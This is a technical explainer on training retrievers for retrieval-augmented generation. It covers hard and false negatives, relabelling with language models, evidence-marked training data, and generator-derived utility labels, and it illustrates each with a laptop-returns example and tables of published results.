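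Many easy passages together can have a considerable effect. If all 4,095 had a similarity of 0.20 to the laptop question, A's probability would fall to 0.035 and the loss would be 3.35. But most would be about unrelated subjects, so they would mainly train the encoder to separate laptop returns from those subjects. That would raise the warranty above unrelated passages almost as much as the returns policy.

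To separate A from B, developers look for hard negatives. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes two main ways to find them. The first is to take the top results of BM25, a standard keyword search, once before training. This is efficient, but it favours passages that share exact words with the question. The second is to take the top results of the retriever being trained and refresh the index during training, as in the ANCE method. The second approach should find B for as long as the retriever ranks it highly, and then find whichever passage replaces it.

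*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes ColBERTv2 on questions about AI policy documents, using mined negatives, human-labelled negatives, or a mixture of the two. Recall@5 and Recall@20 are the shares of all relevant passages that appear in the top 5 and top 20 results.

| Training | MRR | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
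| None (original ColBERTv2) | 0.642 | 0.220 | 0.585 |
| Mined negatives | 0.748 | 0.289 | 0.484 |
| Labelled negatives | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.506 |
| Mixed negatives | 0.726 | 0.301 | 0.484 |

All three versions put a relevant passage nearer the top but retrieved fewer relevant passages in the top 20. In a RAG system, the same training could therefore help a generator that receives five passages but harm one that receives twenty. The test had only 50 questions, so the small differences between kinds of negative probably mean little.

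### Bad examples that contain the answer

Hard negatives are risky because the passages most similar to a question often answer it. Suppose the shop also has a help page that says "Changed your mind? Send your laptop back within two weeks." Nobody has labelled it as a good passage, so the search for hard negatives selects it, which makes it a false negative.

If a false negative has a similarity of 0.78, adding it to the three passages above gives it a probability of 0.456 and 57% of the downward push, more than the warranty passage receives. InfoNCE pushes hardest on the highest-scoring negative, so a false negative does more damage the better it matches the question.

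Missing labels are common because nobody can read millions of passages for every question. In MS MARCO, annotators looked at a few search results and marked the relevant ones, which left an average of 1.1 labelled passages per question. For 100 questions, Qu and colleagues manually reviewed top-retrieved passages that had no label, and judged about 70% of them to be "actually positives or highly relevant". *Mitigating the Impact of False Negatives in Dense Retrieval* (Wang, Zhang and Nguyen, 2024) cites this as a 70% false negative rate. This slightly overstates the result if a false negative has to contain the answer, because a highly relevant passage may not contain it. The figure also covers only top-ranked passages, where false negatives are most likely.

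Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, searched whole training sets for false negatives, which are relevant passages labelled as irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini flagged questions that seemed to have them, and GPT-4o checked the flagged questions.

| Training set | Questions | With at least one false negative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 485,823 | 326,301 | 67% |
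| FiQA-2018 (finance) | 5,500 | 1,833 | 33% |
| Natural Questions (web search) | 58,568 | 19,199 | 33% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 29,096 | 3,577 | 12% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several passages) | 84,516 | 4,756 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 351 | 3% |

These shares are calculated from the published counts, although the accompanying text gives 56% for MS MARCO. They are shares of questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 70% figure, which is a share of passages. MS MARCO questions had an average of 25 bad passages each. Across all the datasets, 58% of the affected questions had only one false negative.

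In Qu and colleagues' experiment, false negatives appeared to outweigh the benefit of hard negatives. MRR@10 on MS MARCO fell from 33.32 to 26.03 when they added the retriever's own top results as negatives. They then trained a cross-encoder and kept only the results it scored below 0.1, which raised MRR@10 to 36.38. Both runs drew on the same kind of search results, so the filtering probably explains the difference.

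### Filtering and relabelling

For questions with a short answer, a developer can discard every candidate bad example that contains the answer. But a search for "14 days" would miss the help page, because it says "two weeks". It would also discard a passage promising delivery within 14 days, which would have been a useful bad example.

One score-based filter discards any candidate that scores above 95% of the good passage's score. With A at 0.70, the limit is 0.665, so the filter would remove the help page but also the warranty. Developers can instead take the scores from a reranker, which may score the warranty lower. But even the best of the six rerankers that Thakur and colleagues tested found only about 53% of the false negatives that GPT-4o had identified on FiQA-2018, and about 64% on HotpotQA.

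Wang and colleagues first make the retriever more confident about the good passage by subtracting β times the average loss over all passages in the batch from the usual loss. Here β is a small positive number, and a passage's loss is −ln of its probability. They then keep a hard negative only if its loss is at least average. In the first laptop example, the losses are 0.98 for A, 0.48 for the warranty and 5.98 for the garden furniture, with an average of 2.48, so the filter would discard the warranty. The extra training may lower the warranty's score before the filter is applied, but until then, its score looks like that of a false negative.

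The alternative is to check whether the passage answers the question. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each suspected false negative with the labelled passage. They then tried discarding the whole question, removing only the false negatives, or relabelling them as positives. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an open model, Qwen3-32B, to extract from each passage a snippet that answered the question, or to report that there was none. The model then ranked the snippets by how directly they answered the question.

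The method relabels a bad passage as good if it has a snippet and ranks above the labelled passage. If it has a snippet but ranks lower, the method removes it from the training set. A bad passage without a snippet stays a bad passage. On average, the method relabelled 1.6 and removed 2.2 of the ten bad passages per question.

Both teams trained the same small encoder, E5-base, on the same seven datasets. They tested it on 16 question sets from BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark, and measured the results with nDCG@10. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top.

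| Treatment of the bad passages | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.508 |
| 95% rule | 0.511 |
| Thakur and colleagues: discard the question | 0.506 |
| Thakur and colleagues: remove false negatives | 0.511 |
| Thakur and colleagues: relabel false negatives | 0.515 |
| Choi and colleagues: remove only | 0.510 |
| Choi and colleagues: relabel only | 0.511 |
| Choi and colleagues: relabel and remove | 0.521 |
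| The same, with Qwen3-8B as the labelling model | 0.501 |

The gains are small, but relabelling also helped a larger retriever in each study. Relabelling seems to work better than deletion because it adds good examples. The labelling model matters at least as much as the procedure. Qwen3-8B relabelled 3.1 passages per question and removed 3.9, and the resulting retriever performed worse than one trained on the original data. Even the stronger models' labels agreed only moderately with human labels on which passages were false negatives (kappa was 0.373 for Qwen3-32B and 0.390 for GPT-4o).

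### Labels of relevance and labels of support

Neither loss defines what makes a passage good. Suppose an annotator marks the warranty as the good passage because it is about the customer's laptop and mentions a period of time, and the returns policy ends up among the bad ones. With the same similarities as before, InfoNCE gives a loss of 0.477. It pushes the warranty's similarity up with a gradient of −3.79 and the returns policy's down with a gradient of +3.77. As training lowers the loss, the retriever becomes less likely to fetch the returns policy, which is the passage that could support an answer.

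Thakur and colleagues found such a label in HotpotQA. For a question about when the premier professional ice hockey league was established, a passage labelled as good gives 1997, the year one of the league's teams was founded, while an unlabelled passage gives the correct year, 1917. GPT-4o also made errors of this type. For a question about whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, it accepted passages about other food magazines.

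If developers label passages by topic, training makes the retriever better at ranking by topic, and Vargas and colleagues argue that most retrievers learn to rank this way. To train a retriever to find passages that support an answer, developers have to label whether each passage contains the evidence. They can ask people or a language model to mark the evidence, or they can infer the label from whether the passage helped the generator answer correctly.

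Choi and colleagues provide some evidence that checking for an answer produces better labels. nDCG@10 was 0.521 when their model ranked extracted snippets and 0.516 when it ranked whole passages. They suggest that whole passages share too much background text to be easy to compare. The difference is small, and BEIR mostly measures relevance, so these scores don't directly show that the retriever found more supporting passages.

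Their rules could also remove the bad examples that matter most for faithfulness. The prompt accepts anything relevant to answering the question, including partial answers. If the model copied "24 months" from the warranty, the warranty would rank below the returns policy and be removed from the training set. The retriever would then not be trained to rank it lower.

The outdated policy would be removed from the training set in the same way, because its snippet, "30 days", contradicts the labelled answer. Labelling passages strictly by whether they support an answer wouldn't help, because the old policy does contain evidence for one. To train a retriever to prefer the current policy, developers would need labels that record which policy is in force, and passages that include their dates or some other sign the encoder can use.

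## Training the retriever on passages marked as evidence

An expert or a judge model can label support by reading each passage and marking whether it contains the evidence. Passages on the same topic that lack the evidence become hard negatives. For the laptop question, the current returns policy (passage A) would be the positive and the warranty (passage B) a hard negative.

Using language models as judges makes such labels much cheaper to collect. The models can also mark many good passages per question, whereas human annotators often mark only one, which Wang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, identify as a source of false negatives. Training on the models' labels should bring more evidence into the generator's prompt, but several of the studies that tried it did not go on to generate answers.

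### Three kinds of label for fact-checking

Sriram, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the Contrastive Fact-Checking Reranker (CFR) to find evidence for or against public claims in *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking*. They used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that annotators had split into smaller questions, each with a written answer and a source article. One claim concerned whether the Covid-19 treatment REGN-COV2 contained fetal tissue. A passage explaining that its developers used mice helps to settle this without mentioning fetal tissue.

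For each question, the system searches Bing and cuts the resulting pages into about 500 overlapping passages of 200 tokens. CFR then reorders the passages. Despite its name, CFR works like a single-vector retriever. It is a fine-tuned version of Contriever, an encoder with 110 million parameters.

To build the training set, a keyword search picked ten web passages per question and up to five from the annotators' source article. The researchers compared three ways of labelling them:

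- With human evidence, passages from the source article are good and the other search results are bad.
- With GPT-4's judgement, GPT-4 reads each passage and decides whether it is relevant to answering the question. It doesn't see the annotators' answer.
- With answer matching, GPT-4 answers the question from one passage at a time. A model called LERC then scores how well a shortened version of each answer matches the annotators' answer. Passages that lead to a score above 0.7 are good, and those below 0.3 are bad.

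GPT-4 would probably accept passage C, the outdated returns policy, as relevant because it states a return period. Answer matching would reject it because "30 days" doesn't match "14 days". But answer matching can also accept a passage that didn't contribute to the answer. If GPT-4 were given the warranty and answered "14 days" from memory, the warranty would count as a positive example.

Sriram and colleagues also found that many of the passages that answer matching rejected were relevant, because a question in AVeriTeC can have several reasonable answers. The final version of CFR therefore combines the good examples from GPT-4's judgement and answer matching, but takes bad examples only from GPT-4's judgement. This gave an average of 5.6 good and 8.4 bad passages for each of 1,229 questions. However, this version loses answer matching's advantage on passage C, which GPT-4's judgement would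 put among the good examples.

### What the labels did to verdicts

The researchers tested each retriever on 200 held-out examples. GPT-4 answered each question from the top-ranked passage, and the system then gave a verdict on the claim. Veracity accuracy is the share of these verdicts that match the annotators'.

| Training | Top passage relevant | Human evidence in top 10 | Veracity accuracy |
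|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Contriever) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| MS MARCO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Human evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's judgement | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Answer matching | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4's judgement, with source articles added | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CFR (final combination) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The published gain of 6% is a rise in accuracy from 0.54 to 0.60, or 12 more correct verdicts out of 200. Contriever trained on MS MARCO, a collection of ordinary web searches, scored 0.59. On two other fact-checking sets, CFR matched this version of Contriever on ClaimDecomp (0.34 for both) and slightly beat it on FEVER (0.63 against 0.61). With 200 examples, an accuracy near 0.6 has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, so these results don't show that marked evidence trains a retriever better than ordinary relevance labels.

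The relevance scores are also not fully independent of the training labels, because GPT-4 produced both with the same prompt. A retriever trained on GPT-4's judgements could therefore score well by learning the kinds of passages GPT-4 rates highly. Training on those judgements alone gave the highest relevance score but raised veracity accuracy by only one point. Training on answer matching raised relevance slightly and tied for the highest accuracy.

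Evidence marked by human annotators was the worst source of labels for veracity. Sriram and colleagues suggest that annotators relied on background knowledge that the encoder lacked, and often chose articles that shared little wording with the claim. Missing labels may also have contributed, because this method treats every search result outside the source article as a negative example.

Veracity accuracy measures whether verdicts are correct, not whether the passages support them. Some of these published claims may have been in GPT-4's training data, and nobody checked its answers against the passages.

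### Evidence that implies the answer

Sriram and colleagues also tested whether CFR could recognise a passage that implies an answer without stating it. GPT-4 wrote six passages for each of 200 questions. One supported the answer indirectly, another looked highly relevant but didn't contain the answer, and the other four answered different questions about the same claim. For a question about how many federal judges Donald Trump had nominated, the misleading passage discussed the nominees without giving a number.

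The retrievers had to rank the indirect evidence first. A random order of the six passages would give a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.41 on average. The original Contriever scored 0.68, the MS MARCO version 0.75 and CFR 0.79. Training on GPT-4's judgement alone gave 0.80, while human evidence and answer matching each gave 0.72.

This is the best evidence in the study that training can help separate a passage like A from one like B. However, GPT-4 wrote the test passages and labelled much of the training data. CFR may have partly learned what GPT-4 labels as evidence, which would help less with passages written by people.

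### Expert-marked evidence in clinical trials

*Beyond Topical Similarity*, by Vargas and colleagues, introduces CERA (Contrastive Evidence Rationale Attention), which trains a retriever on clinical trial reports in which experts have marked the evidence. The data come from Evidence Inference 2.0, a collection of 3,393 reports with questions about how one treatment compares with another. CERA splits each report into chunks and uses the chunks that overlap a marked span as positive examples. The negative examples are the five most subjectively worded chunks from the same report.

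CERA fine-tunes Contriever with a triplet loss and can add a term for the encoder's attention:

L = L_triplet + λ × L_align

In each layer, the encoder gives every token attention weights, which determine how much that token draws on each of the others. CERA represents the whole chunk by the vector of a special token at the start of the text. L_align uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare this token's attention weights in the last layer with a target distribution. The target gives more weight to the words the experts marked, adjusted by part of speech. In passage A, these would include "return" and "14 days". The number λ sets how much L_align counts.

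The researchers tested the retrievers on 1,916 questions. In the table, the baseline is Contriever fine-tuned with conventional hard negatives.

| Retriever | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@50 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Contriever | 0.021 | 0.117 | 0.603 | 0.106 |
| Hard-negative baseline | 0.125 | 0.430 | 0.963 | 0.329 |
| CERA, triplet loss only | 0.202 | 0.561 | 0.980 | 0.430 |
| CERA, λ = 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.539 | 0.978 | 0.417 |
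| CERA, λ = 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.509 | 0.979 | 0.393 |

Compared with the baseline, CERA without the attention term raised Recall@1 by 0.077 and Recall@5 by 0.131. These are large gains for a generator that receives only a few passages. The original Contriever is a poor point of comparison because, at least up to ten chunks, its recall grows almost in proportion to the number of chunks it returns, roughly as it would if they were ranked at random.

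The task was easier than search in a RAG system because each retriever ranked only chunks from the report that contained the answer. This is like giving a retriever the shop's returns policy and asking it to find the right paragraph. It would never have to rank the warranty, which is a different document, so the results can't show whether CERA would rank the warranty below the policy.

Vargas and colleagues also had three judge models (GPT-5.4, Qwen3-Max and Mistral Large 3) score the retrieved chunks from 0 to 3 for factual consistency and usefulness. The judges saw the experts' evidence, so they could credit useful chunks the experts had not marked. The average score for the top-ranked chunk rose from 1.19 with the original Contriever to 1.90 with CERA. A score of 1 means a chunk is consistent with the evidence but mostly useless, and 2 means it is partly useful. Without scores for the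 hard-negative baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing subjective chunks.

### Whether subjective wording marks poor evidence

CERA assumes that subjective chunks make good hard negatives because they contain opinion or misleading explanation instead of evidence. This fits some text in a trial report, such as speculation about why a treatment worked. The laptop passages show how the rule can fail. The warranty, which gives 24 months, and the outdated policy are both as factual in tone as the returns policy, which gives 14 days. The most subjective wording is in the shop's unlabelled help page, which begins "Changed your mind?" but gives the right return period.

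Vargas and colleagues' examples raise a similar doubt. One of their subjective chunks describes where a study recruited its participants, which is neither an opinion nor misleading. In their vocabulary analysis, evidence chunks contained more numbers, comparisons and statistical terms, while the subjective chunks mostly described methods. CERA could therefore do well by learning that numbers and statistics signal evidence. This would be useful for trial reports, where many questions are about measured effects, but it wouldn't help CERA distinguish "24 months" from "14 days".

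In the analysis, the evidence was also closer in vocabulary to randomly chosen chunks than to subjective ones. The random chunks might therefore have been harder to tell apart from the evidence, although the subjective chunks shared slightly more words with the questions. Training one retriever on random chunks from the same reports and another on subjective chunks would help show whether subjectivity matters.

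CERA's forerunner, CER, used the same criterion. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (Vargas and Pedronette, 2025) includes a map of the vectors in which evidence and non-evidence form clearer clusters after training, but the average distances suggest a smaller change.

| Average distance | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
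| Between two evidence chunks | 0.5716 | 0.7766 | 36% |
| Between two non-evidence chunks | 0.5977 | 0.8141 | 36% |
| Between evidence and non-evidence | 0.5901 | 0.8110 | 37% |

Training spread all the vectors out by almost the same proportion. Even after training, an evidence chunk was on average slightly closer to a non-evidence chunk than two non-evidence chunks were to each other. A retriever ranks chunks by their distance from a question, so it can improve without forming two separate clusters, but these distances only weakly support the conclusion that it has learned a general difference between evidence and opinion. Vargas and Pedronette describe their results as preliminary.

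### Faithful explanations of a ranking

Vargas and colleagues report that the attention term improves "faithfulness", by which they mean that the words highlighted to explain a passage's ranking are the ones that determined its score. This is a property of the retriever, not of the generator's answer. CERA could correctly highlight the words that made it rank the warranty first, and the generator could still use the warranty to invent a return period.

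They measure the faithfulness of an explanation in two ways:

Sufficiency = score of the full passage − score of the highlighted words alone

Comprehensiveness = score of the full passage − score without the highlighted words

Suppose passage A scores 0.70 in full, 0.65 with only the highlighted words and 0.40 without them. Sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05, which is good because a low value means the highlighted words nearly reproduce the full score by themselves. Comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, where a higher value is better because it means removing those words lowers the score more.

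| Retriever | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Contriever | 0.4273 | 0.1729 |
| CERA, triplet loss only | 0.2073 | 0.1056 |
| CERA, λ = 0.01 | 0.1250 | 0.1173 |
| CERA, λ = 0.05 | 0.0939 | 0.1113 |

The attention term more than halved sufficiency, from 0.2073 to 0.0939, and slightly improved comprehensiveness. But every version of CERA had lower comprehensiveness than the original Contriever, so removing the highlighted words affected CERA's scores less. Both measures are differences between raw scores, so they tend to be lower for a retriever whose scores vary less. This could explain part of the change from Contriever to CERA.

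The highlighted words also matched the experts' marks only loosely. With the stronger attention term, the two sets of words overlapped by more than half in 17.0% of passages, up from 15.1%, but Recall@1 fell from 0.202 to 0.175. The version without the attention term is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants supporting passages in the prompt.

Neither CER nor CERA was evaluated with a generator, so the claim that CER reduces the potential for hallucination is a prediction based on its retrieval results.

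### Distractors written into the question

Customers often include details that make a search harder, as in "My laptop comes with free repairs for 24 months, but how long do I have to return it?" Mentioning repairs makes the question more similar to the warranty, even though the customer is asking about returns. LORE, a method from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' *Logic-Oriented Retriever Enhancement via Contrastive Learning* (2026), trains retrievers on questions like this.

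LORE starts with a question and a list of passages already labelled as good or bad in the dataset. A language model rewrites the question to include material from some of the bad passages while keeping its original meaning. The model links the added material to the original question with one of eight relations, such as contrast or cause. The bad passages it used become distractors, and the other bad passages remain ordinary negatives. For example, if a question about a laptop were rewritten to mention the warranty, a passage about the warranty would be a distractor and one about garden furniture would be an ordinary negative.

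The loss is a version of InfoNCE that gives the distractors more weight:

p₊ = exp(s₊/τ) ÷ [exp(s₊/τ) + β Σ exp(s_distractor/τ) + α Σ exp(s_negative/τ)]

The loss is again −ln p₊. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 3, so each distractor counts as three identical passages. In the earlier InfoNCE example, tripling the warranty's weight lowers A's probability from 0.377 to 0.168 and raises the downward push on the warranty from 6.21 to 8.31.

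A false negative would also get this extra weight if the language model used it in the rewritten question. This is a real risk because LORE rewrites training questions from MS MARCO, which has many missing labels.

LORE trains only the question encoder. The passage vectors stay the same, so the new encoder can be adopted without rebuilding the index. The table gives results on rewritten test questions for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, one of two encoders the researchers trained. Each cell shows results for the original encoder, ordinary InfoNCE training and LORE, in that order.

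| Test set | Supporting passages in the top 3 | Distractors in the top 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.8% / 59.7% / 65.5% | 70.0% / 50.5% / 23.8% |
| MuSiQue | 39.6% / 53.7% / 59.3% | 83.9% / 70.4% / 36.9% |
| MS MARCO | 47.0% / 51.6% / 69.3% | 84.3% / 82.0% / 20.2% |

The improvement carried over to HotpotQA and MuSiQue, although the rewritten training questions came only from MS MARCO. With ten passages per HotpotQA question, LORE found about as many supporting passages as ordinary training (89.6% against 89.3%) but let in far fewer distractors (62.8% against 87.0%). If distractors lead a generator to invent answers, letting in fewer of them could reduce unfaithful answers even when recall barely changes.

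On the original questions, retrievers trained with LORE and with ordinary training found nearly equal shares of supporting passages, within 0.6 points of each other in the top three. The large differences came from test questions that a language model had altered in the same way as the training questions. A customer who asks in ordinary wording how long they have to return a laptop might see no benefit. Marking near misses also doesn't guarantee a better retriever. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) found no reliable gain in ranking quality from using answer-support labels to choose and weight hard negatives.

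Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that LORE consistently improves generation, but they report only retrieval results, so LORE's effect on unfaithful answers is unknown.

### Matching facts in radiology reports

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, did evaluate what the generator wrote. Their system, FactMM-RAG, takes a patient's chest X-ray and retrieves the report of another patient whose X-ray appears to show the same findings. A generator that reads both images and text then writes a report for the new patient.

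To find good training examples, the researchers looked for pairs of reports with matching facts. A tool called RadGraph extracts the medical terms in each report and the relations between them, such as a finding and its location. The similarity of two reports is:

similarity = 2 × shared items ÷ (items in the first report + items in the second)

If one report has ten items, the other has eight, and they share six, their similarity is 2 × 6 ÷ 18 = 0.67. Pairs above a threshold become good examples, and the retriever learns to fetch the second report when given the first patient's X-ray. Raising the threshold helped until it excluded too many useful pairs. The bad examples are the other reports in the batch, so this method doesn't specifically train the retriever to reject near misses.

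Sun and colleagues trained the system on 125,417 X-rays with reports from one hospital and tested it on 1,624 others. F1CheXbert measures how well the generated report agrees with the radiologist's on five conditions, and F1RadGraph measures how much the medical terms and relations in the two reports overlap.

| System | F1CheXbert | F1RadGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without retrieval | 0.496 | 0.234 |
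| Same retriever design, without matching-fact pairs | 0.537 | 0.237 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.602 | 0.257 |
| FactMM-RAG's retrieved report, without a generator | 0.605 | 0.249 |

Training on pairs with matching facts raised F1CheXbert by 6.5 points and F1RadGraph by 2 points compared with the same design without those pairs. This supports evidence-based training more strongly than CFR's results do, because the gain is larger and the test set is eight times the size. On X-rays from another hospital, the gain shrank to 2.1 points on F1CheXbert and disappeared on F1RadGraph. Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator on the retrieved reports, so some of the gain may have come from training the generator on better examples.

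The last row of the table suggests that the generator contributed little to these scores, since returning the other patient's report unchanged would have scored about as well. A better retriever will improve the output of a generator that mostly repeats what it receives. These results are weaker evidence about a generator that combines several passages or relies on its own memory.

Both scores compare the output with the radiologist's report on the same patient, so they measure correctness, not faithfulness. An output can easily have one without the other, because the retrieved report describes a different patient. If that patient has a pacemaker and the new patient doesn't, a generator that copies the mention of the pacemaker is faithful to its source but wrong about the new patient.

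## Training the retriever on passages that helped the generator

A developer can also label passages without anyone reading them for evidence. The developer gives a generator the question with one passage at a time and assigns each passage a *utility label*, which records whether the generator produced the known right answer. Sriram and colleagues' answer matching did this with GPT-4 as the generator. Other methods take the labels from the same generator that will use the retriever's passages.

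The right answer to the laptop question is 14 days, so passage A, the current returns policy, would probably count as a good example and passage B, the warranty, as a bad one. As with answer matching, passage C, the outdated policy, would also be a bad example if the shop's list of right answers is current. Utility labels share answer matching's weakness, because a passage that doesn't support the answer can count as good if the generator answered from memory.

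### Joint training and Hindsight

Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator of their original RAG system together, by raising this sum over the top *k* passages:

P(y | q) = Σ_d P_R(d | q) × P_G(y | q, d)

y is the known answer to question q. P_R(d | q) is the retriever's score for passage d, converted to a probability, and P_G(y | q, d) is the probability that the generator produces y when d is in its prompt. The sum grows when the retriever assigns higher probability to passages that make the answer more probable, so the passages don't need to be labelled.

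This works less well when a question has many good answers. In *Hindsight*, Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues (2021) studied Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia passages. Many passages could suit the same remark, but the recorded reply uses only one. This creates a conflict in training the generator. It should assign the reply a high probability only when given the passage it came from, so that the retriever can be trained to find that passage, but it should also learn to write from any suitable passage.

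Their solution is a second retriever, the guide, which searches with both the conversation and the recorded reply. It works only during training, since no reply exists yet when a real user writes. Training raises this quantity, in which Q is the guide's distribution over passages:

E_{d∼Q}[ln P_G(y | q, d)] − KL(Q ‖ P_R)

The first term trains the generator on passages the guide selects. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two retrievers' distributions, and reducing it makes the ordinary retriever imitate the guide. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the guide ranked the speaker's actual source first in 72.4% of cases. The ordinary retriever placed that source in its top ten in 63.9% of cases, up from 52.8% with joint training.

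Paranjape and colleagues also measured how much the generated text drew on the passage in the prompt. Their score, Novel-F1, is the word overlap between the two, discounting common words and words already in the conversation. In the table, "best of five" means the generator wrote one reply from each of the top five passages and only the highest overlap counted.

| Data | Joint training | Hindsight |
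|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, top passage | 17.46 | 20.78 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, best of five | 25.39 | 34.24 |
| MS MARCO questions, top passage | 25.39 | 26.49 |
| MS MARCO questions, best of five | 39.45 | 40.47 |

The gains were much smaller on MS MARCO, where the question alone usually identifies the right passage. Few studies of retriever training measure anything this close to faithfulness, but the training also changed the generator, so the gains can't all be attributed to the retriever. Word overlap is also a weak sign of support. The answer "You have 24 months to return a laptop" would share most of its words with the warranty without being supported by it. Paranjape and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't capture correctness.

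### REPLUG

REPLUG, which Shi, Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains only the retriever and leaves the generator unchanged. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforced Contrastive Learning* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) describes how it uses 128 tokens of ordinary text as the query, rather than a question, and looks for passages that make the next 128 tokens more probable.

The method turns two sets of numbers into distributions over the same passages and reduces the KL divergence between them:

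P_R(d) = exp(s_d/γ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/γ)

Q(d) = exp(p_d/β) ÷ Σᵢ exp(pᵢ/β)

L = Σ_d P_R(d) × ln(P_R(d) ÷ Q(d))

- s_d is the similarity between the query and passage d.
- p_d is the probability that the generator gives the right text with passage d in the prompt.
- γ and β are temperatures.

The table applies this to the laptop question, with γ = 0.1, β = 0.2 and invented probabilities for "14 days".

| Passage | Similarity | Retriever's distribution | Probability of "14 days" | Target distribution |
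|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.377 | 0.80 | 0.926 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.20 | 0.046 |
| Garden furniture | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.028 |

The loss is 1.27, and swapping the similarities of A and B would lower it to 0.54. This loss trains the retriever to reproduce the generator's full graded preference, including the small difference between the warranty and the garden furniture, whereas InfoNCE divides the passages into good and bad ones.

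### How R3 labels passages during training

Zhou and Chen return to good and bad examples in their method, R3, but produce the labels while the retriever is training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current retriever fetches 20 passages for a training question.
2. The generator, Llama 3 8B, reads the question with one passage at a time, and the system computes the probability of the right answer.
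3. Two thresholds sort the passages into positives, negatives and discards.
4. A contrastive loss updates the retriever, using one positive and one negative.

Every training update changes the retriever's passage vectors, and re-encoding millions of passages each time to search with the current version would take too long. R3 therefore uses SIDR, a retriever whose vectors have one entry for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. SIDR can compare a question's vector with a plain list of the tokens in each passage, and these lists stay the same throughout training. The current retriever then encodes and reorders only the 20 passages that this search finds.

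Writing out an answer for every passage during training would also be slow. Before training, the system fetches 100 passages per question, has the generator answer from each, and checks whether the output contains the right answer. It also records the answer's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This gives the two thresholds:

T⁺ = the highest probability among passages that led to a wrong answer

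T⁻ = the lowest probability among passages that led to the right answer

During training, a passage is positive if its probability is above T⁺ and negative if it is below T⁻. The system discards the rest. Here is an invented example with five passages instead of 100.

| Passage | Generator's answer | Probability of "14 days" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, current returns policy | 14 days | 0.62 | Right |
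| Help page that says "two weeks" | Two weeks | 0.40 | Wrong |
| Laptop buying guide without a return period | 14 days | 0.25 | Right |
| B, warranty | 24 months | 0.15 | Wrong |
| C, outdated returns policy | 30 days | 0.05 | Wrong |

T⁺ is 0.40, from the help page, and T⁻ is 0.25, from the buying guide. If the retriever fetches three new passages with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, the first is positive, the second is unused and the third is negative.

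Two of the outcomes in the table are misleading. The help page supports the right answer but fails the check because its wording differs, and the buying guide passes although the generator answered from memory. The thresholds would discard both passages, but R3 uses them only in the second half of training. In the first half, R3 uses the outcomes in the table directly, so the buying guide could serve as a positive and the help page as a negative.

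The system picks a positive passage at random and uses the negative that the retriever ranks highest, which makes it a hard negative. On Natural Questions, this gave an accuracy of 39.8%, compared with 38.7% when the negative was also random. The loss is similar to InfoNCE, with the other passages in the batch as further negatives. It is also applied in reverse, so the retriever also has to match each passage to its question. When Zhou and Chen replaced this loss with a KL loss like REPLUG's, the improvement levelled off earlier. They suggest that a small encoder can't reproduce a language model's fine-grained preferences.

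### What R3 gained

Zhou and Chen tested R3 on three sets of factual questions, on PubHealth, a set of health claims to check, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one passage in the prompt. E5 is a widely used retriever trained on far more data.

| Test set | Original SIDR | E5 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
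| Natural Questions | 42.2 | 43.2 | 47.8 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| HotpotQA | 39.1 | 35.7 | 47.1 |
| PubHealth | 63.5 | 64.7 | 69.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| Average | 52.7 | 53.0 | 57.9 |

The published gains are 5.2% over the original retriever and 4.9% over the best alternatives, both in percentage points. The first is 5.1 when calculated from the table. Training took less than a day on four GPUs.

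The gain from R3 depends on the retriever's earlier training. In a separate test on Natural Questions, R3 raised accuracy by 5.4 points for a retriever trained only on MS MARCO, but by 1.4 points for one already trained on Natural Questions. Changing the generator can improve scores more than R3 does. With ten passages in the prompt, the original retriever paired with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored higher than R3 with the plain version on all four sets tested, including 73.3% against 66.2% on TriviaQA.

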